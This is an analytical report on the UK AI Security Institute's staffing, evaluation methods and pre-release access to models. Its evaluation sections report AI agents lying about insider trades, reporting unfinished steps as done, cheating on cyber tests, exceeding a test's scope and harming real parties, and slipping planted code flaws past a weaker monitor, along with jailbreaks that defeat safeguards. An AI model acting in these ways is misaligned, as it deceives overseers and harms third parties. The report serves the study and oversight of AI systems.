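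New recruits have therefore been offered the same cash pay for about three years while prices rose. Their pensions improved a little, since the higher base salary at Level 5 adds nearly £1,700 a year to the employer's contribution, but this is unlikely to sway a young researcher with an offer from OpenAI. These figures cover new offers and do not show how pay changed for existing staff. A government that copies the allowance should decide at the start whether it is a fixed sum, so that total pay rises with each civil service pay award, or a top-up to a fixed total, as it seems to have been here.

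The pay is very good by civil service standards. The average civil servant in London earned about £39,000 when the first adverts appeared. But AI companies pay much more, and the gap at the top has become enormous. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that many of the Institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages. *Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI shaken by billion-dollar pay, exits and fears*, published by Ynetnews, described a reported package of up to $1.5 billion for one Meta researcher, Andrew Tulloch. His case is extreme and a poor guide to what an ordinary research engineer gives up. He has also decided to leave Meta, so even pay on that scale doesn't guarantee that someone stays.

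The AI Security Institute could afford to pay more. A hundred people at the bottom of Level 5 would cost about £12.3 million a year in pay and pension contributions, before payroll taxes, which is less than a fifth of the £66 million a year the Institute reports as its funding. The tighter limits are the civil service's pay rules, and probably also how it would look to pay an engineer several times as much as a minister.

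Secondments are one way around those limits, because the home employer can often keep paying the salary. The Commission's 2024 review gives the example of an unnamed department that could not match industry pay for a systems engineer who specialised in running untrusted code safely, so it took the engineer on secondment. But if the home employer is an AI company, the secondee's salary and career depend on a firm the government may have to criticise.

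### Fixed terms and keeping people

Two-year appointments make recruiting easier, because people are more willing to leave a company for two years than for good. Some of the Institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty". The appointments also regularly bring in people from the companies who have recent knowledge of how those companies work.

The drawback of fixed-term appointments is that the team has to keep replacing people. The 24-month terms on the 2025 list will nearly all run out during 2027. Before then, the Institute has to persuade each person to stay and find a lawful way to keep them. It can ask the Commission for an extension, or the person can win an open competition. One of the ten exceptions also allows departments to make suitable temporary staff permanent, subject to the Commission's rules. A manager who leaves this until the last few months will probably lose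 people who would have stayed, because AI companies can make an offer in a week.

In May 2024 the Institute named four research leaders: Irving, Gal, Leung and Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist from Oxford. By the end of September 2026 the first three had left those posts. Irving started in April 2024 and stayed about two years, and Leung stayed nearly three. Those are reasonable stays for people with so many other options, but short for leaders of a research programme.

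Irving's departure was the most damaging because others left too. In June 2026 he and members of the Institute's Alignment Team, which studied how to make AI systems behave as intended, announced a non-profit research organisation called Resolution. The founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the team, and more of the team's researchers were to follow. The founders planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, mostly in Berkeley, and acknowledged that they might worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

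Resolution has announced a $160 million grant (roughly £120 million) from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The government added the same amount to the Institute's funding in October 2026. Resolution describes its pay as "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though below what the leading AI companies offer in shares. The Institute competes for staff on its mission. It could tell a researcher at OpenAI that public service was worth a pay cut, but a well-funded non-profit can offer a similar mission and better pay.

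Irving gave family reasons for leaving, not frustration with the bureaucracy. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the Institute his favourite job to date. He thought friction with the rest of government had fallen because good results had persuaded officials to allow the team more freedom. He had reason to write favourably, since he was staying on as an adviser and encouraging people to apply for his job, but he had already decided to leave and could have said nothing.

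In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for someone to work on pay and retention, including the technical allowance and "non-standard reward approaches". The advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describes this work as a top priority for the Director and the chief technology officer. The appointment is sensible, but it came about three years after the Taskforce first admitted that it couldn't compete on pay. A new team should probably make a similar appointment in its first year. It should also publish the share of technical staff who leave each year, which is a better guide to retention than the departures of a few well-known people.

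### Nationality and vetting

Nationality rules broadly limit most civil service jobs to UK, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans, which would have excluded many American and Chinese researchers. The Institute has an exemption for technical jobs. It can hire people of almost any nationality for them and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, while policy and operations staff have to meet the normal rules.

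The Institute has not applied the exemption in all of its adverts. It told candidates for the research scientist jobs that DSIT could not sponsor visas "through this campaign" and that the usual nationality rules applied. The Institute may have had a reason, such as the open competition it used for those posts. But a strong candidate in California who read only that advert would reasonably have concluded there was no point in applying.

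Security clearance requirements are harder to get round. Every recruit has a criminal record check and a basic check of identity and background. The next two levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most sensitive material, usually requires ten years of residence.

This conflicts with hiring abroad on two-year terms. A researcher who arrives from the United States may qualify for the lower clearances only when the appointment is about to end. The Institute partly deals with this by setting vetting requirements for each job, and some roles need none. A new team should do the same before it advertises. It could separate research that needs no clearance from work that involves secrets, and recruit people who already live in the country for the secret work. If it waits until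 people have arrived, it may find that an expert on biological weapons can't see the intelligence the job requires.

Vetting also makes retention a little harder. Ellie O'Shea, a recruiter at Trident Search, told The Stack that clearance makes people more valuable to later employers and helps them earn more. A security contractor may therefore benefit from a check that the government paid for and waited for.

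### Movement between the Institute and the companies

The Institute hired Leung from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind, and it tests both companies' models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cited such hires as one reason the industry respected the Institute. People who have built these models know where the weaknesses are likely to be, and a government probably could not run good tests without hiring some of them.

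The danger is greater when people move the other way, from the Institute to the companies it tests. A tester on a two-year contract will soon need another job, and those companies are among the most likely employers. Even an honest researcher may word a critical finding more gently, or spend longer on a different company's model. The Institute already has a reason to be tactful, because companies give it access to their models voluntarily. As Irving told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs." The hope of a job at one of them would give individual staff a personal reason as well.

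In the clearest recent case, Matt Clifford, vice chair of the Taskforce's first advisory board, took a role at Anthropic and resigned as chair of the research funding agency ARIA in September 2026. According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary select committee said that questions remained about conflicts of interest. The case shows that outsiders will question the Institute's impartiality when someone who helped to build it joins a company it examines, though it is not evidence that the Institute's tests were biased.

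The main protection is the business appointment rules, which cover jobs people take after leaving government. The Civil Service Commission has given independent advice on how departments apply these rules since 13 October 2025, as it announced in its notice *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*. DSIT publishes its decisions on senior leavers. When David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, left in December 2025 to become a consultant, the department's conditions included limits on what he could work on before he left.

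A testing team most needs restrictions of that kind. A researcher who starts talking to a developer about a job should tell a manager at once and stop testing that developer's models, because the conflict of interest begins well before the researcher resigns. The published decisions cover senior people, but a fairly junior member of a red team may know more than the director about how to break a particular company's safeguards. The Institute would do well to apply the same rule to testers of every grade.

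### Fairness and the Commission's safeguards

Open competition exists to stop officials from giving public jobs to their friends and political allies. The Taskforce's early recruiting relied on personal contacts in a field where many of the leading people already knew each other, so it was less likely to reach a capable engineer who had never met anyone in AI safety. Class approvals make this worse if managers use them to appoint people they already have in mind.

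The Commission says it kept the checks but moved them. Candidates still go through technical and behavioural interviews, the Institute reports each appointment, and the names of the best-paid staff are public. People appointed by exception are bound by the same Civil Service Code as other civil servants, including its duty of impartiality. The Commission also audits departments. In a full audit, it examines six recruitment campaigns and six exceptions in detail. If it finds repeated problems, it can withdraw a department's freedom to approve its own exceptions.

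These are substantial protections, and publishing names is probably the most useful, because journalists and rival candidates can look people up. But the Commission helped design the process it now polices, and its account of the pilot presents it as a success and includes a grateful quotation from Leung. The Commission has not published how many candidates the Institute considered for each job, or where the Institute found them. That information would show whether the Institute had looked beyond its own networks.

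All 15 of the Institute's appointments on the 2025 list were for 24 months, whether the person was a software engineer or the head of a research team. In its 2024 review of exceptions that departments approve for themselves, the Civil Service Commission criticised some departments for asking for the full two years without explaining why they could not run an open competition sooner. It recommended exceptions only for as long as a competition was impracticable. The Institute may have had a good reason for the longer term, since few people would leave a company for a six-month contract. Still, it seems to have offered two years as standard rather than deciding the length for each post.

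The number of exceptions also has a practical limit. Owen (2025) reported in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* that the Commission considered 442 between January and November 2025, including 176 for posts at or above Pay Band 2. A regulator can examine a few hundred cases properly, but if every department short of engineers asks for class approvals, it will have to rely increasingly on what the departments report.

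The technical allowance also creates unfairness inside the office. The pay and reward lead, who helps fix the allowance, earns £44,620 and doesn't receive it. A Level 4 researcher's base salary is less than £3,000 higher, but the allowance brings their total pay to at least £85,000. The Institute pays researchers more because it can hire a good HR specialist for £44,620 but not a good AI researcher. But about half of the Institute's staff are non-technical, and its researchers depend on them to get contracts signed and computers delivered.

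## Running the first evaluations of AI models

### Making tests or bringing them in

In July 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce had about four months until the Bletchley summit and too few researchers to write all its own tests, so it relied mostly on outside organisations. It had 11 partners by 30 October, and by February 2024 Hogarth counted more than 20.

Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks and judged how well a language model could do each one. Faculty, an AI company, looked for ways round models' safeguards. ARC Evals (soon renamed METR), Apollo Research and Redwood Research studied how people might lose control of AI systems that act on their own. OpenMined, a non-profit, worked on software that lets researchers use models and data they can't hold themselves. The other partners in October were Advai, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Gryphon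 Scientific and RAND.

The Taskforce had demonstrations ready 18 weeks after it was set up. By early 2024 the Institute had tested a frontier model before its release, and the Chancellor mentioned the test in that spring's Budget.

The team's own researchers started small before the summit, tracking models' scores on microbiology questions and testing chatbots for bias. By April 2024 the Institute was using a private bank of over 600 chemistry and biology questions, 10 cyber challenges of its own, and jailbreaks its staff wrote. Private questions are a better test because a model may have been trained on public ones and their answers. The Institute also kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could tune a model to pass.

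Outside specialists continued to help build the Institute's tests. Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse had joined by February 2024, and external hackers wrote some of the later cyber tasks. A new team could sensibly use outside specialists too, as long as it decides which questions to ask and does the final grading itself.

### The demonstrations at Bletchley

On the first day of the summit, the team gave 10-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The Institute, which signs its technical work as UK AISI, described the research behind the demonstrations three months later. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that they were meant to show a mixed audience the state of the field, not to present robust research.

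On misuse, Trail of Bits concluded that language models might help a novice with a limited number of hacking tasks. Its experts judged the models' output but did not compare novices with and without a model, so the study could not measure how much a model helps. A comparison of models with web search found that both usually gave much the same information. A model could sometimes add coaching and troubleshooting, but it was also wrong often enough to set a novice back. Faculty's results were clearer. Simple prompts broke one model's safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated attacks took only a couple of hours.

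To test for societal harm, the team asked a model to act as a teenager's friend and recommend a career. They changed the parents' occupations but kept the teenager's interests the same. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent. In the less affluent case, it usually suggested becoming a historian. The test was well designed because only the parents' occupations changed, and the difference in recommended career would affect what someone earned.

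The loss-of-control demonstrations used *AI agents*, models that can use software tools and take a series of steps towards a goal. METR told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent planned a phishing attack, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. Apollo Research put an agent in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal and then gave it an inside tip. The agent traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. In Redwood Research's experiment, a weaker model checked a stronger model's code for deliberately planted flaws and missed them about half the time.

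Apollo's 70% figure applies to one invented scenario that put the agent under heavy pressure, so it doesn't estimate how often agents would deceive people at work. The Institute made the same point.

The Institute's account gives little detail on the session about unpredictable progress, but one of its in-house studies is relevant. Language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. This was probably the most useful figure for the ministers attending, because it suggested that a reassuring test result might soon be out of date.

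### Automated question sets

After the summit the Institute needed tests it could repeat on one model after another. The cheapest was a large set of questions that software could ask and mark. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe how the Institute built these sets:

1. Experts write questions from the point of view of a particular user. A novice's question might contain a common misconception that the model has to notice.
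2. The experts write marking guidance that defines correct, partly correct and incorrect answers. People or models try the draft questions, and the team revises both questions and guidance over two or three rounds.
3. The team looks for the prompts and tools that get the best performance from the model. It does this on one group of questions and runs the final test on another, so that it doesn't simply tune the model to the test.
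4. The model answers each question about five times, because its answers vary, and the team averages the marks.
5. Another language model marks the answers. When the AI system under test is new, human experts also mark 50 of its answers for each question set as a check.
6. People answer the same questions to provide a baseline.

The Institute prefers open questions to multiple choice, since a model can often pick the right option by ruling out the wrong ones. An open answer of 100 to 400 words is also closer to what a chatbot's users see, but it is much harder to mark.

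The Institute also automates tests of agents. Many of these are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the agent must break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Marking is easy because it only requires checking whether the agent submitted the right text. The testers give the model a *scaffold*, software that lets it run commands, edit files and see the results before choosing its next step.

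Automated tests can cover many subjects in a few days and show how one model compares with the last, but they can't show whether a person could use the answers. A model might answer every question from a virology textbook correctly and still give poor advice to someone whose experiment has just failed. The Institute therefore uses automated tests mainly to decide what to examine more closely. The international network of government testing bodies, NAAIMES (2026), expects automated tests to be among the first that any new evaluator runs, so this limitation matters most to beginners.

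### Expert red-teaming

The Institute has subject experts red-team models by exploring their abilities as well as attacking their safeguards. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two approaches. In scenario-based probing, the expert takes a defined activity, such as a particular crime, and checks how much the model can help with each step. In goal-based probing, the expert starts with a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and sees how far the model gets.

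An expert can notice things that no one thought to put in a question set. For example, a model may give a correct protocol but leave out a warning that any experienced scientist would add. The expert can also ask for the missing detail, as a real user would.

Expert time is expensive, so red-teaming covers fewer subjects than automated testing, and the Institute usually tries each scenario only once. One success shows that the model can help under some conditions, but not how often it would. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different expert might have succeeded.

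### Uplift studies

An *uplift study* directly measures whether AI makes people better at a task. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group an AI model and the other only the internet, and set both the same task. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, calls this the gold standard for judging how much a model helps someone do science.

Suppose 100 novices each plan a harmless laboratory procedure. All can use the internet, and 50 can also use a chatbot. Experts who don't know which group wrote each plan pass 20 plans from the chatbot group and 10 from the other group.

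- Pass rate with the chatbot: 20 ÷ 50 = 40%
- Pass rate without it: 10 ÷ 50 = 20%
- Uplift: 40% − 20% = 20 percentage points, or twice the success rate

Chance could explain part of the difference. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50), or about 9 percentage points, and the usual 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either side of the result. The true uplift could plausibly be from about 2 to 38 points. With only 20 people in each group and the same pass rates, the range would be about −8 to 48 points, so the researchers could not rule out that the chatbot made no difference.

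Uplift studies are expensive because they need many participants, who may work on the task for weeks, so a team can't run one for every subject or every new model. Researchers also can't ask people to make a real weapon, so they choose a safe task that needs similar skills and hope the result also applies to weapons. A written plan is weaker evidence than laboratory work, because much of the difficulty in a laboratory is finding out why something went wrong.

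By October 2024 the Institute was combining the methods in three tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. A worrying result led to another one to two weeks of closer work, with some expert red-teaming. If those results were also worrying, the Institute could spend several more weeks on full red-teaming and possibly an uplift study. This saved time, but a false negative in the automated tests could mean that nobody did the closer work. The Institute recognised this risk and said that how well the automated tests predict the results of the more intensive ones was an open question.

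### The exercise of April 2024

In April 2024 the Institute used its own software, Inspect, to test five language models that were already on the market. It published the results that May in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and did not explain why it withheld their names. One likely reason is that the Institute depended on the companies' goodwill. Naming the models would also have revealed which one was easiest to misuse. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model, but outsiders could not check the results or see which company needed to improve.

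The Institute tested the models' cyber skills with 83 public capture-the-flag challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones that it had written itself. A model had three tries at each challenge and passed if it succeeded once. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university set they could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but made no progress on any other type of problem. They scored about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, which the Institute took as a sign that they had not simply memorised solutions. That inference is reasonable, but 10 challenges are too few to confirm it.

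The models answered over 600 questions on basic and advanced biology, advanced chemistry and automating laboratory work. The Institute compared their answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models did about as well as the experts, though Yellow gave more incomplete answers and Green was slightly weaker. Models sometimes invented commands when writing code for laboratory robots.

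This was the most striking result, but it relied on a comparison with very few experts. Two answered the basic biology questions, and three answered those on chemistry and on automation. Others might have scored noticeably higher or lower. And because the questions tested knowledge, the result did not show that a novice with a chatbot could do what a PhD scientist can.

The Institute tested the models as agents on tasks rated by how long a human software engineer would need. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take less than an hour, such as repairing a fault on a Linux computer. They completed none of the longer tasks, which could take a person four to 20 hours. Green completed under 10% of the short tasks, and the Institute did not give it the long ones. The models often made a good plan but then failed to test their work or correct an early mistake. They sometimes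 reported finishing steps they had not finished.

The Institute tested the safeguards of four of the models by asking them harmful questions, first plainly and then with a simple jailbreak for each model. Without a jailbreak, most models refused most of the time, although Green complied with up to 28% of the private questions. With a jailbreak, every model complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question. The testers also used the jailbreaks on harmless questions about similar subjects and saw no substantial fall in accuracy, so a user who broke the safeguards would probably get correct information.

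These 2024 scores are now out of date. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, brought together two years of the Institute's tests. Computer Weekly reported that many models could by then complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, and that in 2025 a model had for the first time completed a cyber task that would need an expert with up to 10 years' experience. Safeguards had improved, but the UK government acknowledged that testers could still get round them in every system they had tried.

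### Joint tests with the United States

In late 2024 the Institute and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested two models before their release. The models were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The two institutes ran separate tests and helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results. They gave each company the initial findings before it released its model.

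Both institutes tested Claude and o1 on hacking and software skills, and they also tested Claude's safeguards. The US institute published its biology results, but the UK institute did not publish its own for either model. Agencies including the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health helped the US institute with o1.

The institutes published a summary and a long technical report on each model, 28 days after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. The main scores appear in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figures in brackets are the best scores among the older models the institutes tested for comparison.

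| Test | Tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine learning model | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

An "apprentice" task needs the skills of someone with one to three years in cybersecurity. The Claude test included only 14 of these, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Claude's 36% was therefore five tasks and the older model's 29% was four, so the apparent progress was a difference of one task.

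The summary puts o1 at 36% on the apprentice tasks, ten points behind the best comparison model, but the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) puts both models at 46%. The technical report is probably safer to cite because it also sets out the method. The institutes should have caught this mismatch before publication, since most people read only the summary.

When Claude failed a task, the UK's cyber experts gave it hints or corrected its course to find out how much help it needed. On one apprentice task, which involved stealing an administrator's login, they told Claude the right strategy and gave it the outline of the code, but it still could not write a working attack. On a much harder task, it found two of the three weaknesses but showed no sign of being able to exploit the most important one. These findings are more useful to a minister than a score of 36%, because they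 show that a novice would have needed skills that the model could not supply.

The institutes said only that they had a "limited period" of access and didn't give the number of days. This matters because a model's failure at a task after three weeks of testing is much better evidence that it can't do the task than a failure after three days. The companies' documents added little. Anthropic confirmed the test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned the institutes' work but left out the results.

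### How an evaluation goes wrong

The most common danger is that testers underestimate a model because they haven't found the best way to use it. Evaluators call the search for that way *elicitation*, and it includes rewriting prompts, giving the model better tools, training it further on similar tasks and getting round its safeguards. In the o1 test, the version that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers changed the scaffold to help it recover from errors and reran all the tests. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might still do better on many of them. o1's 50% on software engineering may therefore reflect these faults more than its ability to program.

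The testers' own mistakes have the same effect. In the Claude test, they found several problems that the automatic scores alone would not have revealed. A change to the UK's computer systems made one of the agent's tools time out, and the agent lacked the name of the computer it was supposed to attack. Fixing these faults improved its performance. In other cases, Claude captured the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, so the testers counted these by hand as correct.

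Elicitation methods don't carry over easily between models, and UK AISI later described current ones as "part science, part craft". A prompt that helps one company's model may do nothing for another's, which makes comparisons unreliable. The institutes had tuned their agents particularly for Claude, so some of its lead over rivals may have come from the extra tuning.

Automatic marking is another weak point. In April 2024, the Institute's marking model hardly ever passed an answer that human experts had failed, but it was less reliable on partly correct ones. Its agreement with the experts was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among the experts was 0.8.

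Longer answers were harder for a model to mark reliably. Pencharz and colleagues asked models for full instructions to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without spreading the change to other plants. The marking model rated 86% of the answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, as feasible. But when human experts checked a small sample of the answers rated feasible, taken from across the models, they lowered the marks of more than 70%. Many answers relied on a generic piece of DNA to carry the new gene, and the marking model was too lenient about this, since the rules required a named one. Some of the downgraded answers may still have been feasible, but the 86% figure is clearly too unreliable to report to ministers without a warning.

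Human baselines can mislead too. The Institute tried paying people for each answer, with a bonus for correct ones. Some participants typed short wrong answers to hard questions and moved on, which lowered the human scores and made the models look better by comparison. The Institute now asks colleagues how they would cheat a payment scheme before it uses one in a large experiment.

Testers of unreleased models are usually in a hurry because the company has a launch date, so the Institute tries to do most of the work before the model arrives. Its staff write and review the method, the planned analysis and even a draft of the report, which leaves the testing period for running the tests and checking the results. Planning in advance also makes it harder to pick the most interesting result afterwards and present it as what the tests were meant to investigate. The Institute has also considered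 testing an earlier, similar model while there is more time, but the testers would then have to show that the two models are similar enough.

### Why the Institute issues no safety certificates

The Institute has said since February 2024 that it does not aim to declare any AI system "safe". Its reasons are sound, though this may disappoint a minister who has funded a testing team.

A test can show that a model is able to do something more reliably than it can show that the model is unable to, because the testers may have used poor prompts or run out of time. After release, millions of users will spend far longer with the model than the testers did, and some will find better methods. The company may also change the model after the test. Both 2024 reports warned that an updated version could give different results, and that the findings didn't indicate whether either model was fit for release.

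The tests also cover only part of the danger. In the Claude exercise, the UK assessed six of the nine kinds of hacking skill on its own list and left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Even testing all nine would measure only the model, while an attack's success also depends on the attacker and the victims' defences.

A certificate also needs a pass mark. By October 2024 the Institute had begun work on *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a developer should take specific precautions, but no agreed set existed. If the Institute had issued certificates anyway, companies could have used them in their marketing, and the Institute would have found it awkward to report a danger in a model it had already approved.

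### What the early methods missed

In summer 2026 the Institute published two findings that cast doubt on the scores from its standard tests. *Updates on AISI's work* gives the main results.

Testers normally cap how much an agent can do before they count it as having failed. In April 2024 the limit on short tasks was 300,000 *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the 2024 joint tests, the US institute stopped its cyber agents after 100 messages. The Institute has now found that higher limits change how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast AI seems to be progressing. An attacker with money could keep an agent running well past the point where the testers stopped.

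This probably doesn't overturn the main agent result from April 2024. The models finished none of the longer tasks, even though the Institute allowed 10 million tokens for them, over 30 times the limit for the short tasks. But a limit that hardly mattered for those models could make later ones look much less capable than they are, because later models can make use of a much longer run. Testers should report scores at several limits so readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

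The other finding, from July 2026, is that models had cheated in all of the Institute's cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it gets the result without doing what the test was meant to measure, perhaps by finding a copy of the answer that the testers forgot to remove. Capture-the-flag tests are vulnerable to this because automatic marking checks only the flag, not how the model got it. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* makes a similar criticism of pass rates in general, that two models with the same score may have behaved very differently.

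Models look weaker than they are when computing is limited, and stronger when cheating goes undetected. Testers can't assume that these errors cancel out, because their sizes will vary by model and test. They have to read at least a sample of the transcripts, which record each step the agent took, and include successful runs in that sample. Testers have an obvious reason to investigate a failure, but they can easily accept an expected success without checking it.

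## Getting access to unreleased models without a legal power

UK law gives the Institute no right to access AI models before their release. Since 2023 it has relied on companies agreeing to share them, which worked well enough for ministers to put off legislation. The arrangement failed in autumn 2026, mainly because of a decision in Washington.

### What "access" can mean

The lowest level of access is what every customer has. Testers can use a chatbot or connect their own software to the model, which is enough for question sets, agent tasks and jailbreaks, as in the Institute's tests of April 2024. But the results come after the public has the model. A wrong or evasive answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge or a safeguard may be hiding it.

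Early access gives testers the same tools before release. The version they receive may be unfinished, as OpenAI's o1 was in 2024, so it is worth also asking for the final version, even for a few days, to repeat the most important tests.

A version without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting round them. Testers can compare it with the normal version to see how much protection the safeguards add. The Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. The public version might have refused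 the task, so the deeper access probably revealed behaviour that ordinary testing would have missed, but it also made the test more dangerous.

The deepest level of access covers a model's reasoning and internals. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but companies often show users only a summary. With the full text, testers can look for signs that a model has recognised a test or is planning to hide something. The internals include the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers who have them can look for patterns of internal activity linked to deception, or train the model further to see whether it has an ability it did not show.

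Companies rarely hand over the weights of their best models, because anyone who stole a copy would have the whole model. As a compromise, a company can run the researchers' experiments on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone study those models in depth, but the most capable models are generally not among them.

### From a promise to written agreements

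In June 2023 Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. Because of the "or", a company could arguably meet this commitment by giving priority access to a model it had already released.

At Bletchley that November, a larger group of companies, including Meta and Microsoft, agreed that governments should have a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and did not specify how much notice a company should give or which version of a model it should share.

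The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies initially signed. The companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. The text was much weaker on outside testing, which companies would consider "as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies those governments approved of. This wording seemed to let the US government partly decide whether a foreign government's testers counted for an American company.

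By then journalists were asking whether the companies had kept their earlier promises. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know how long the Institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The government replied that it would share findings with developers and expected them to deal with any risks before launch. In April, Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the Institute pre-release access, with Google DeepMind the main exception. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not satisfy separate testers in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

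The Institute had already tested one model before its release, but it had not named the model, so outsiders couldn't settle the argument. Its joint tests with the US institute later that year were better evidence, because the two institutes named both models and their developers.

From 2025 the arrangements became more formal. The government signed memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intent, with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July. Both covered the use of AI in public services as well as security. The Institute's agreement with Google DeepMind that December was more specific about research. It provided for sharing models, data and ideas, and for joint research on subjects including how to monitor a model's written reasoning. The Institute also has an agreement with Microsoft. Such documents help when staff change, because new staff can see what their predecessors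 agreed. But they don't give the Institute a legally enforceable right to a model.

The Institute said it had tested 16 models in its first year and over 30 by December 2025. Some of these were already on the market, so the totals don't measure how much early access it had. If a company withheld a model until launch day, the Institute could still test the public version and count it. A more useful record would list which version of each model the testers received, when they received it, and how many days they had before release.

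### What each side gains and gives up

For the government, the main benefit of early access is time to prepare. In April 2026 two ministers wrote to business leaders about the growing danger of AI-assisted cyber-attacks. Their letter, reported by the law firm Wiggin, cited the Institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Businesses received this warning while only a small group of organisations could use the model. Ministers also value what the Institute learns informally. One told the House of Lords that working with developers gives the Institute "good insight into what is happening in development today", according to Westminster Brief.

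The company gets skilled testing, some of it from people with secret knowledge of real attackers. It can also tell customers and politicians that a government has examined its model. Cooperation weakens the case for compulsory testing too, and a large developer probably values that more than it minds lending a model for a few weeks.

In return, the Institute gives up some control over what it publishes. It withheld the names of the five models it tested in April 2024, and later that year it left its biology results out of the joint reports. Security is a good reason to keep some biology findings secret, but a reader can't tell whether a result was left out because it is dangerous or because it would embarrass a company.

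The company also controls the timetable. If it hands over the model a week late, the testers usually lose a week of testing, because the launch date stays the same. Irving's comment about preserving relationships suggests that a team will think carefully before criticising a model if it needs access to the company's next one.

The Institute's defenders reply that cooperation gets faults fixed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and developers have changed their safeguards in response. This is a good reason to keep a fault private until the developer has had time to repair it, but not afterwards. Before its first test, a new team should settle when it can publish the faults it finds. It could give the developer a fixed number of days to check a draft for trade secrets and factual errors, but no veto over publication.

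### The interruption of autumn 2026

The first warning came in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the Lords on 16 June, a minister cited the Institute's pre-release access to Mythos and Fable as evidence that the UK took AI security seriously. A peer replied, Westminster Brief records, that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen.

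The restrictions were temporary, but later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". By July the White House was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

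On 1 September Anthropic launched one new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 was for general use, while Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and was only for vetted users. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the Institute for pre-release testing. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the Institute.

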